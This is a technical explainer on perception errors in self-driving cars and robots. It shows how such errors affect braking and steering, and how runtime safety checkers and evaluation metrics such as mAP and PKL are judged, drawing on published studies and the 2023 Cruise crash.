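# Perception errors in autonomous vehicles and robots, and how to judge the systems that detect them

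## Perception models and the checkers placed around them

Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots act on a list of nearby objects that a perception model updates many times a second. The model is a neural network trained on labelled examples to produce this list from camera images, radar echoes or lidar scans (distances measured by laser pulse). Such models are good enough for driverless taxis. Waymo's vehicles had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But the models also miss objects, misplace them and detect objects that aren't there, and a vehicle that acts on a wrong list may hit something or brake hard unnecessarily.

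A checker is a second component that monitors the perception model, or the vehicle as a whole, and raises an alarm when the system should not rely on the model's output. Engineers also call it a runtime monitor or a safety monitor. The alarm triggers a fallback, such as warning the driver, slowing down, stopping or switching to a simpler controller.

### From sensors to steering

The traditional software of a self-driving car runs as a sequence of steps. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead. From a frame of raw sensor data, the perception model reports an object with a class ("cyclist"), a position, a size and a confidence score. Tracking links this report to those from earlier frames to estimate the cyclist's speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and speed that avoid those positions, and control converts the path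 into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each step takes the previous step's output as given, so if the cyclist is missing from the objects passed to planning, the chosen path may not leave room for them.

End-to-end driving models merge these steps. In the pure form, as Waymo (2026) describes it, one network receives raw pixels and outputs steering commands. Vision-language-action policies do something similar for robots. A network receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs the arm's next movements. A merged network can still overlook a cyclist or a cup, but it may not produce a list of objects that someone could check for the omission, in which case the mistake first becomes visible as a wrong movement.

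### How perception goes wrong

A perception model can fail to report an object that is there (a missed object) or report one that is not (a ghost object). *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) adds wrong classes, such as a pedestrian reported as a car, and wrong sizes. The model can also misplace an object. If it places a stationary truck three metres too far away, the vehicle has three metres less to brake in than the planner calculated.

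Detections can also be correct but late. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception model that runs at 10 frames a second and point out that the car keeps moving while an error goes unnoticed. At 50 km/h it covers about 1.4 metres per frame, so if an obstacle goes undetected for ten frames, the car has roughly 14 metres less in which to brake.

Missed objects were the most common perception error in the fatal crashes that Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Perception Simplex*. They found four fatal crashes under autonomous control with public investigation reports. In three of them, the system had not detected a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a roadside barrier). In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Four crashes are a small sample, and Bansal and colleagues warn that these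 descriptions record how each system responded, not necessarily what caused the crash.

A classifier's confidence score does not reliably reveal such errors. The score usually comes from a function called softmax. The network computes a raw number xᵢ for each class it was trained to recognize, and softmax converts these numbers into scores pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). The scores are all positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. With two classes and raw numbers of 8 and 4, the first class scores 0.98, whether or not the image shows either class.

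Cheng and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training networks to recognise handwritten digits and then feeding one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of these, the network named a digit with a score between 0.95 and 1. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes the same pattern in robots, whose networks often err with high confidence on data unlike their training data. Vehicles regularly meet such data on the road. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road when the model's training set had no class for dogs. Engineers can rescale the scores to make them less extreme, which helps to flag unfamiliar inputs, but Ferreira and colleagues find that score-based methods do less well at flagging the model's actual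 errors. A missed object has no score to check, because the model scores only the objects it reports.

In a laboratory test, human annotators have already marked the true objects (the ground truth), so an error is a mismatch with their labels. On the road, nobody has labelled the scene, and a checker cannot easily work out the right answer itself. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Checkers therefore use indirect evidence, such as a second sensor, the laws of motion, consistency from one frame to the next or unusual activity inside the network.

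### A simple checker

*Perception Simplex* runs a lidar routine with no learned parts alongside ordinary self-driving software. A lidar sends out beams at a series of vertical angles. The routine takes the points that two neighbouring beams hit and computes the slope of the line between them. The line is nearly level on a flat road and nearly vertical on the back of a truck. The routine counts anything steeper than a threshold (10 degrees in the test on recorded data) as an obstacle. It does not try to tell a truck from a wall, because the car should avoid both.

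The checker then goes through the obstacles one by one. If the perception model's list already covers an obstacle, the checker does nothing. If not, it computes whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop, and brakes if so.

Because the routine is simple, Bansal and colleagues can prove that, under stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the routine's settings. Low obstacles must be close before detection is certain, and this limits the car's speed, because it has to be able to stop within that distance. With speed v, processing delay L and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is vL + v²/(2a). For a simulated car that had to stop for the rear of a sedan, 0.75 metres high, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. The stopping distance at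 that speed is about 21 metres, much shorter than the lidar's range of 100 metres. Above the limit, the checker still brakes, but the car may only slow down before hitting the obstacle.

The routine did well on real recordings. In 16 clear-weather scenes from a public Waymo dataset, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison matched the routine's detections to all but 163 of them. The researchers inspected these 163 by hand and counted no real misses. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or out of place and 10 to one vehicle that the routine had split into two boxes. The test does not show how often the routine would brake unnecessarily. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road.

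### Checking the output or the action

*Perception Simplex* checks the output of perception by comparing two lists of obstacles, whereas the older engineering practice is to check the action. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the 747's control laws. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design. Such checks suit machines whose instruments are dependable and whose main difficulty is control. In a self-driving car, perception is the least dependable part, yet according to Ferreira and colleagues, traditional monitors often rely on its results without checking them. A checker that only confirms that the planned path stays two metres from every reported object will approve a path straight through an unreported one. The source of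 an action checker's information about the road therefore matters a great deal.

Robotaxi companies do use separate layers. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes an onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories its driving model generates, and in 2026 Waymo called this layer independent, AI-based and non-negotiable. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a moving car, unlike a chatbot, offers no chance to refresh the answer. That is a sound reason to check the model's output, but Waymo competes with firms that rely on single end-to-end systems, and describing a layer doesn't show how much it prevents. An undated job notice from Zoox, another robotaxi company, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes a collision avoidance system that runs parallel to the main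 AI and processes raw sensor data itself, using geometric algorithms and deep learning. The learned part can presumably recognise more than a slope rule can, but it is harder to analyse and might fail in the same scenes as the main model.

Jackson and colleagues' design instead requires the main system to submit evidence with every action it proposes, for instance a set of lidar points, signed by the sensor, that together show a clear path ahead. The checker only tests whether the evidence supports the action, without interpreting the scene. This is a much smaller job than finding the evidence, and a small, formally verified program can do it.

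What the system does after an alarm needs as much scrutiny as the alarm itself. Rahman and colleagues mention handing control to a less capable but safe system or to a human operator, though people who have had nothing to do for an hour are poor at taking over suddenly. For robots that work next to people, *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) matches the response to the assessed risk, so the robot slows down at "warning", makes a protective stop at "danger" and makes an emergency stop at "emergency". A machine-checked proof establishes that the robot carries on unrestricted only if the assessed risk is "safe". The proof does not cover the assessment itself, so if the system overlooks a person and rates the risk as safe, the robot carries on. Stopping can also cause harm, because a humanoid robot in mid-stride can fall over when it tries to stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026)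 trains a model to estimate, from the robot's current state, the probability that a stop would succeed, so that the robot can stop before that probability drops too low.

### Safety against availability

A checker could prevent every collision the vehicle might cause by never letting it move, but such a checker would be useless. Jackson and colleagues say a checker should be sensitive, tolerant and verifiable. A sensitive checker keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions, a tolerant one intervenes only when it has to, and a verifiable one is small and simple enough for proof or exhaustive testing. They argue that a conventional checker with its own simplified perception cannot have all three properties at once. In snow, for example, a lidar routine that treats snowflakes as obstacles will keep stopping the car. A crude filter removes some real obstacles along with the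 flakes, and a filter good enough to tell them apart is probably too complex to verify.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict in simulation in *Synergistic Simplex*. They placed a stationary obstacle on the road and replayed commands recorded without it, so that the driving model behaved as if the road were empty. They ran each set-up ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it every time, and the *Perception Simplex* checker always stopped the car before a collision. They then moved the obstacle into the neighbouring lane, close to the car's path. The unprotected car passed it safely in all ten runs. The car with the checker finished only one run in ten, because the checker's lidar routine had no information about lanes and braked for an obstacle that was not in the way.

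To fix this, the researchers gave the checker the driving model's lane lines, so that it could ease off the throttle instead of braking for an obstacle in the next lane. The car then finished seven runs in ten, still without a collision. This change makes the checker depend on part of the system it checks. The researchers reply that a car with wrong lane lines is in danger anyway. But by their own analysis, when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the risk is at least as high as with the plain checker, and in this test one network produced both outputs.

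*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) measures a checker by its safety gain (the danger it removes), its residual hazard (the danger that remains) and its availability cost (the useful operation it takes away). A developer who reports only one of these leaves out what the buyer most needs to know, because a checker can easily achieve a high safety gain by stopping the car too often.

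An evaluator of a checker starts by tracing how perception errors affect braking and steering, then decides which errors are dangerous, how reliable the checker has to be, and whether its method can detect those errors at all. The evaluator scores the checker on recorded data, then runs the whole vehicle or robot with and without it to see whether acting on its alarms helps. Further tests look for situations in which the perception model and the checker fail together, and all the tests are repeated after every update. Finally, the evaluator reviews service records for both crashes and unnecessary stops.

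## Following a perception error to the brakes and steering

A perception error causes harm only when it changes what the vehicle does. A missed object delays braking, and a wrong position or speed changes when braking starts. A wrong class can lead the planner to expect the object in the wrong place, and a ghost object makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. How much these errors matter depends largely on how much room the vehicle has left.

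### Half a second without a detection

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps onto the road 22 metres ahead. The system needs 0.5 seconds from first detection until the brakes take hold and then slows the car at 7 m/s². The stopping distance, vL + v²/(2a), is 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres, so the car stops 1.3 metres short of the pedestrian.

Now suppose the perception model runs at 10 frames a second and misses the pedestrian in the first five. The car covers another 6.9 metres before the reaction time begins. When the brakes take hold, the pedestrian is 8.1 metres away and the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. Its speed at impact is √(v² − 2ad), where d is the remaining 8.1 metres, which gives 8.9 m/s, or about 32 km/h.

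| Frames missed | Distance left when the brakes take hold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1 m | stops 1.3 m short |
| 1 | 13.7 m | hits at 5 km/h |
| 2 | 12.3 m | hits at 17 km/h |
| 3 | 10.9 m | hits at 23 km/h |
| 5 | 8.1 m | hits at 32 km/h |
| 10 | 1.2 m | hits at 48 km/h |

The impact speed climbs steeply at first because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. At 7 m/s², it loses 13 km/h in the final metre alone. A two-frame delay is enough to cause an injury here, though it would make no difference if the pedestrian were 40 metres away.

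*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this effect as an increase in the braking a car needs once it detects an object it had missed. In the example, the deceleration needed to stop in time rises from 6.4 to 11.9 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can usually provide on a dry road.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, produced such delays in closed-loop simulation. Their car had two simple controllers, automatic emergency braking and an adaptive cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. They altered the list of objects sent to the controllers. When the car in front vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, braking began 0.6 seconds late on average and 27.3% of the runs ended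 in a collision, compared with none under normal perception. Part of the problem arose after the car in front reappeared, because the controllers treated it as a new object and assessed the danger from scratch.

The paper is about attacks on lidar, but it introduces the errors after the perception step, so the results apply equally to accidental errors. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Ganiuly and colleagues report that emergency braking never exceeded 6.0 m/s² in the undisturbed runs, but also that it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of cases under the same conditions.

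### Wrong positions, speeds and classes

Many emergency braking systems act on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Ganiuly and colleagues set theirs to brake when this fell below 1.2 seconds. If the perception model overestimates the distance by 20%, the calculated time is also 20% too long, so the system brakes only when the true time to collision is 1.0 second, which is 0.2 seconds late at a steady closing speed. The measured delay in their highway runs was longer, averaging 0.5 seconds. When the model underestimated the distance, the system braked too early. Emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent, and average speed in stop-and-go traffic fell by 8.1%.

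Speed estimates are more sensitive to errors than position estimates, because tracking typically derives speed from the change in position between frames. If an object's reported position jumps by half a metre between two frames 0.1 seconds apart, the object appears to have moved at 5 m/s. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but makes the estimate slower to respond when the object actually speeds up.

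*DODGER* (2026) describes a humanoid robot walking among five pedestrians whose perception system merged two of them into a single, almost stationary obstacle. As the estimated size of this obstacle changed, the system computed a speed that neither person had. When the system later separated the two, one of them, who was hardly moving, briefly seemed to be approaching the robot. At that moment, the robot's safety measure, which combines the distance and relative motion of each obstacle, dropped to its lowest value of the run, although the distance was still adequate. The robot reached its goal without a collision. A checker that watched this safety measure would have raised a false alarm because the measure relied on the same faulty speed estimate.

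Misclassifying an object affects the next step, prediction. Suppose a perception model reports a cyclist as a pedestrian, and the prediction software uses a walking speed of about 1.4 m/s. It predicts that she will travel 2.8 metres in two seconds, but if she is riding at 5 m/s she will travel 10 metres. Software that also uses her tracked speed makes a smaller error, but may still predict that she will stop or turn as abruptly as someone on foot. If the class keeps changing, as it did before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the predicted path may keep changing too.

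A wrong class often does no harm, though. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out that misclassifying an obstacle is not critical if the car stops for it or avoids it anyway. They add that one planner may handle ghost objects well but wrong classes badly, while another may do the reverse. An evaluator therefore can't rank perception errors by severity without knowing which planner receives them.

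### Braking for nothing

When a car detects a ghost object (one that isn't there) in its path, it calculates a short time to collision, as it would for a real object, and brakes. Ganiuly and colleagues inserted ghosts in highway runs and found that they triggered emergency braking 41.8% of the time. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the ghost lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Such braking risks a rear-end collision, because the driver behind may not expect a full stop on an open road.

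Ghosts can also affect planning more often than missed objects do. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared a low-compute detection setting with a more thorough one on recorded traffic, using PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates several candidate paths and picks the best. Changing the setting altered the planner's safety score in 45 traffic situations. When the researchers removed the ghosts and left only the missed objects, changing the setting altered the score in 6.

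This doesn't mean that missed objects are less dangerous than ghosts. Both settings missed more than half of the objects in view, so many of the misses were the same in both and didn't affect the comparison. The experiment also placed each ghost on the road as a stationary object, and it scored single moments without letting the car drive on. It does show that a more sensitive detector can cause problems of its own. The thorough setting found 7.7 objects per situation, compared with 5.4 for the less thorough one, but it also doubled the number of ghosts, from 0.83 to 1.68.

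### What tracking filters out

Tracking removes many brief errors before they reach the planner. When a new object is detected, a typical tracker opens a provisional track and passes the object on only if further detections follow in roughly the right place, so a false detection that lasts one frame never reaches the planner. When an established object goes missing, the tracker moves it forward at its last known speed for a few frames before deleting it, so a one-frame gap has almost no effect on the planner.

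This works well as long as errors in successive frames are independent. A perception model that randomly misses an object in 10% of frames would miss it five times in a row with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But successive frames are nearly identical. If the model misses a white trailer against a bright sky, it will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later, and the tracker will receive no detection of the trailer in either frame. Piazzoni and colleagues likewise suggest that long gaps in detection may be slightly more concerning for safety than sporadic ones. Ghosts can persist for the same reason. A reflection or a picture of a person on the back of a van remains in view, and the tracker confirms it as it would a real object.

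Filtering also takes time. Ganiuly and colleagues cut needless emergency braking by 63.7% by requiring an obstacle to be present in three consecutive frames before braking could start. At 10 frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. With this delay, the car in the pedestrian example would hit her at 17 km/h, even though the perception model had detected her from the start. The delay matters most for objects that appear suddenly and close by, and less for those the car has been tracking for a while.

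Keeping objects in memory for longer can also create ghosts, such as a pedestrian the tracker still reports after she has left the road. Detections that come and go every few frames can make both rules fail. When Ganiuly and colleagues made detections flicker in this way, the car alternately braked and accelerated in 52.4% of the runs.

They also tried a cautious rule that slowed the car whenever detections became unstable, which amounts to a simple checker with a fallback. It reduced collisions after missed objects on the highway from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and increased average travel time by 6.8%. However, the rule can't respond to an object that the model has never detected, because there are no detections to become unstable.

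### Putting realistic errors into a simulator

To learn how often perception errors end in collisions, an evaluator needs thousands of drives with realistic errors. One way to get them is to generate every camera image and lidar scan in simulation and run the real perception model on them. This is slow, and synthetic images differ from real ones in ways that can change the model's mistakes.

A perception error model takes the true list of objects from the simulator and, without simulating the sensors, returns the list that a real perception system might have reported, with some objects missing, displaced or falsely added. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed the idea, and Piazzoni and colleagues later gave it a general form. If W is the true set of objects and E is the error, the vehicle perceives W + E and responds with R = DP(W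 + E), where DP is the driving policy, which covers every step from the object list to the vehicle's behaviour. Engineers estimate the distribution of E by running a real detector on labelled recordings, and the simulator then draws errors from that distribution.

The distribution has to capture more than an average error rate. Detection gets worse with distance, when one object hides another, and after a miss in the previous frame. An error model that sampled misses independently for each object in each frame would produce mostly one-frame gaps. Tracking would fill these gaps, making the vehicle look safer than it is.

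Newer models learn such patterns from data. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, trained a neural network to imitate three camera-based detectors, including errors such as reporting one car twice at different distances. They then searched the plausible errors for those that most worsened a learned planner's driving, and raised its collision rate by up to 85%. Because they searched for bad cases, the figure shows that realistic errors can make the planner fail, but not how often they would on the road. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses error models to design controllers that allow for faulty perception from the outset.

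A simulation that starts from the object list contains no images, lidar points or network activity. It can therefore test a checker that looks for implausible motion, but not one that needs raw sensor data, unless the evaluator also models what that checker would have reported.

### From missed hazards to accident rates

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) calculates accident probabilities without simulating any driving. Its model divides a trip into eight states, depending on whether the car is at an intersection or between two, whether it is going faster or slower than 15 m/s, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The rates at which a car moves between states come from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, there is a fixed probability that the perception system misses it at first and detects it a little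 later, possibly too late.

If the car had a 10⁻³ probability of overlooking a hazard and its driving policy made no mistakes of its own, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 10⁻³, and that of a minor accident was 1.2 × 10⁻³. When the researchers lowered the probability of overlooking a hazard to 10⁻⁴, both results fell roughly tenfold. They consider even 10⁻³ very optimistic for current perception. Failures between intersections contributed more to the risk than failures at intersections in fast driving, but less in slow driving.

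The tenfold drop is about what we would expect, since for rare events the risk is nearly proportional to the number of overlooked hazards. The absolute figures are much less certain, because the researchers had no data on how often a late detection ends in an accident. In the recordings, a car driving fast between intersections met about 170 new braking situations an hour. Even at a tenth of that rate, a car that overlooks one hazard in a thousand would overlook about 150 in 9,100 hours. The model's accident probability of 0.1% therefore requires almost every late detection to be harmless. This may be reasonable for gentle slowing in traffic, but a late detection of the pedestrian at 22 metres is not harmless.

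Popov and colleagues also let the driving policy fail while perception worked perfectly. The resulting probabilities were 1.2% for serious accidents and about 2% for minor ones. These are 12 to 17 times as high as the probabilities for perception failures, though the paper describes them as two orders of magnitude higher. The comparison is loose because it sets a failure probability per hazard against a failure rate over time, but it raises the question of how many collisions begin with perception errors.

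### Collisions with objects the car had detected

Closed-loop tests suggest that the effect of perception errors on driving depends heavily on the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested two planners with the output of three real detectors and, for comparison, with the true objects from the labels. A drive counted as a success if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, broke no rule and did not stall. With the true objects, PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of drives and Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, in 56.8%. More accurate detection helped PDM-Closed with all three detectors, mainly by preventing collisions, but it helped Diffusion Planner with only two. Even perfect perception would not have prevented most of Diffusion Planner's failures.

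*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared several ways of running a detector, using 465 simulated drives for each. There were 6 preventable collisions when the detector ran on full-resolution images, and 2 with a method that finds the places where an object would change the planner's decision and directs the detector there. These counts are too small to show which is safer, and the paper describes the experiment as a test of braking behaviour. The method did lead to less needless hard braking, and that difference was statistically significant.

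In end-to-end models, perception and planning share one network, but some of these models still output detections along the way. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used these detections to sort collisions by cause in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They ran two such models, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, in a photorealistic simulator that puts another vehicle in the car's way. In about 96% of the collisions, the model had detected the other vehicle.

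Their definition of "detected" is generous. The model has to report the vehicle only about half of the time while it is between 5 and 35 metres away, so some of these collisions may have involved detection gaps as long as the one in the worked example. The definition also ignores errors in position and speed. But with a stricter threshold of 70%, the share for DiffusionDrive was still 89.3%. A second result supports the same conclusion. When the researchers retrained only the planning layers, on 50 generated scenes plus ordinary driving, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and SparseDrive's from 28.0% to 12.2%.

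The tests used one simulator and included no pedestrians or cyclists, which are harder to detect than cars, so the 96% can't be assumed to apply to city streets. Where the finding does hold, a checker that compares object lists would find few errors, because a correct list still led to the wrong movement. Only a checker that examines the planned movement could catch such a failure.

The balance of causes is different for indoor robots. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) analysed the failures of a robot that finds its way through buildings by reading signs and asking people. In the real-world runs, wrong detections made up 33% of the causes and missed detections 27%, while none were planning or control errors. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 15 causes, so they are rough. In simulation, planning and control errors were the most frequent cause, at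 29%. The consequences of the detection errors were mild, with the robot wasting time reading posters it had mistaken for direction signs.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In one well-documented crash, a perception error led a robotaxi to choose the wrong fallback. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, published an investigation of the crash that includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the investigation's several timelines into one.

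At about 9:29 p.m., an unoccupied Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing an intersection in San Francisco side by side. A pedestrian had walked across the Cruise car's lane against the signal and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 35 km/h. Until then, the Cruise software had tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked predicted paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route, so the car did not slow down.

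The impact threw the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane, where she landed 6.6 metres in front of it. As she tumbled and then lay on the road, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. In response to an unidentified "occupied space" ahead, it sent the first braking command 0.25 seconds before the car struck her at about 30 km/h.

She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by requesting the brakes at that moment or earlier. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman replies that physics did not rule out stopping in time, and that a car which had just recorded a person being hit a few feet away had reason to brake before she landed. The two positions are compatible because Exponent's limit leaves no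 time to react after she entered the lane. Avoiding her would therefore have required the software to treat the first collision as a warning.

After the impact, the software used the most recent tracking data to determine where on the car the collision had occurred. The pedestrian was so low and close that the car's own body largely hid her from the lidars, which detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software inferred from this that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact.

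The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian. After a side impact, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software rejected the position. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again about a twentieth of a second later, with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

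A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software interpreted as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

The decisive error behind the dragging was the car's wrong estimate of her position, combined with the fault in the map. The failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not cause it, because after a collision Cruise's software treated everything other than a large vehicle as a vulnerable person and would have chosen the same response either way. Koopman also faults the design, arguing that when a person had recently been hit and the car had then lost track of them, it should have needed a remote operator's permission to move again. The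 operators connected after the car had already started moving.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, as summarised by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the defect could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

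## Deciding which errors are dangerous and how reliable the checker must be

The Cruise car made several perception errors within a few seconds, and only some of them affected what happened to the pedestrian. Recordings of ordinary driving contain thousands of errors, most of them harmless, so a checker that caught 99% of them could still miss the few that lead to a collision. Before measuring anything, an evaluator has to write down which errors count as hazardous and how many of those the vehicle may fail to detect.

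### Working back from the harm

A hazard analysis starts with a list of harmful events, such as hitting a pedestrian or causing a rear-end collision by braking needlessly. The evaluator then asks which vehicle actions could cause each event and which perception errors could cause those actions. The resulting definition of a dangerous error should be precise enough for two people to sort the same recording in the same way. For example, "misses a pedestrian" is too vague and should be narrowed to something they can check, such as "fails to report a pedestrian in the car's path while the car can still stop in time."

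*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines an object's criticality as the need to perceive it to avoid a safety-critical situation. For example, a car behind the vehicle and driving in the opposite direction has no criticality. Criticality depends on position and speed, and the rule used to calculate it can greatly change the result.

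*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* applied two such rules to the errors of three detection systems on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The cautious rule tested whether the recording car and a missed vehicle could collide within five seconds if both accelerated, braked or swerved within normal limits. Under this rule, 2,946 misses would have required braking at 4 m/s² or more. The narrow rule projected a single path for each vehicle and tested whether the two would overlap, and under it 47 misses would have required braking that hard. Neither rule used a map, and about 90% of the missed cars that the cautious rule flagged as critical were outside the recording car's path. The narrow rule can fail to flag a car that is about to turn across the road. An evaluator who reports a count of hazardous errors should therefore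 state the rule used, and preferably also give the count under a second rule.

The definition also needs a deadline. The pedestrian in the earlier example appeared 22 metres ahead of a car that needed 20.7 metres to stop, so the car had to detect her within 0.09 seconds to stop in time. Any time a checker takes to confirm an alarm counts against that deadline. A later detection could still reduce the impact speed, which may justify a second deadline for limiting injury.

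### What average precision leaves out

The usual score for object detectors is mean average precision, or mAP. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps a labelled object's box by enough, often 50% or 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the model detects. Accepting less confident detections raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision for one class of object is the area under the curve of precision P against recall R, AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

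The calculation doesn't include an object's distance from the car, its speed or its direction of travel. If a test set contains 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians, missing a parked car 80 metres away lowers recall for cars by 0.001, and missing a pedestrian directly ahead lowers recall for pedestrians by the same amount. If the set contained only 100 pedestrians, missing her would lower recall ten times as much, although the danger would be the same. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, note that ghosts are also scored this way, so one directly in front of the car is penalised roughly as much as one 30 metres behind it.

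mAP is also a poor guide to hazardous errors because it averages over many confidence thresholds, while a vehicle uses only one. It scores each frame separately too, so five misses in a row lower the score as much as five spread over a minute. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in the position, size, heading and speed of detected objects, but it doesn't weight objects by danger either.

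### Measuring the change of plan

Philion and colleagues propose judging a detector by how much its errors change the driving plan. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), uses a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict where a car will go. The network receives the map and the objects from the last two seconds. For 16 moments over the next four seconds, it gives a probability for each 30-centimetre cell of a grid around the car. The evaluator runs it once with the labelled objects o* and once with the detector's output A(s), and compares the two predictions of the car's position x:

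PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), measures how much a probability distribution P differs from another distribution Q. It is zero when the two are identical, so a perfect detector scores zero.

For example, suppose that, given the true objects, the network assigns a 90% probability to stopping for a pedestrian and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities swap, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If it instead misses a distant parked car and the probabilities shift to 89% and 11%, the divergence is about 0.0005.

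PKL measures how much an error changes the car's plan, which is not the same as how dangerous the error is. A ghost that stops the car on an open road can score as badly as a missed pedestrian, and when Philion and colleagues tested a leading detector, most of its worst-scoring errors involved ghosts close to the car. The score also depends on what the car is doing. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), the same detector's average PKL was 0.77 over all scenes but 0.13 when the car was stationary, while its mAP hardly changed. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes the opposite problem, in which ghosts near the car sharply changed the costs that a planner assigned to its options but barely changed the resulting behaviour, so PKL stayed low.

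The main evidence for PKL is a survey. Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and 79% of 730 responses sided with PKL. The respondents were online workers, and some of their comments suggested they had misunderstood the task. The survey shows that PKL matches common intuition better than NDS does, but it didn't test whether PKL predicts crashes.

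### Scoring collision relevance and delay

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that starts from standard measures of detection and tracking quality and reduces them for dangerous misses and late detections. The paper went online in December 2025 but dates from a 2020 conference.

To find dangerous misses, the evaluator projects the car and every labelled object forward for 1.1 times the car's braking time. A missed object is safety-critical if it comes closer to the car than the minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe driving. The likely impact speed and the type of road user determine a factor, which is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury and 0 for a probable death. If a frame contains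 several misses, the lowest factor applies to the whole frame.

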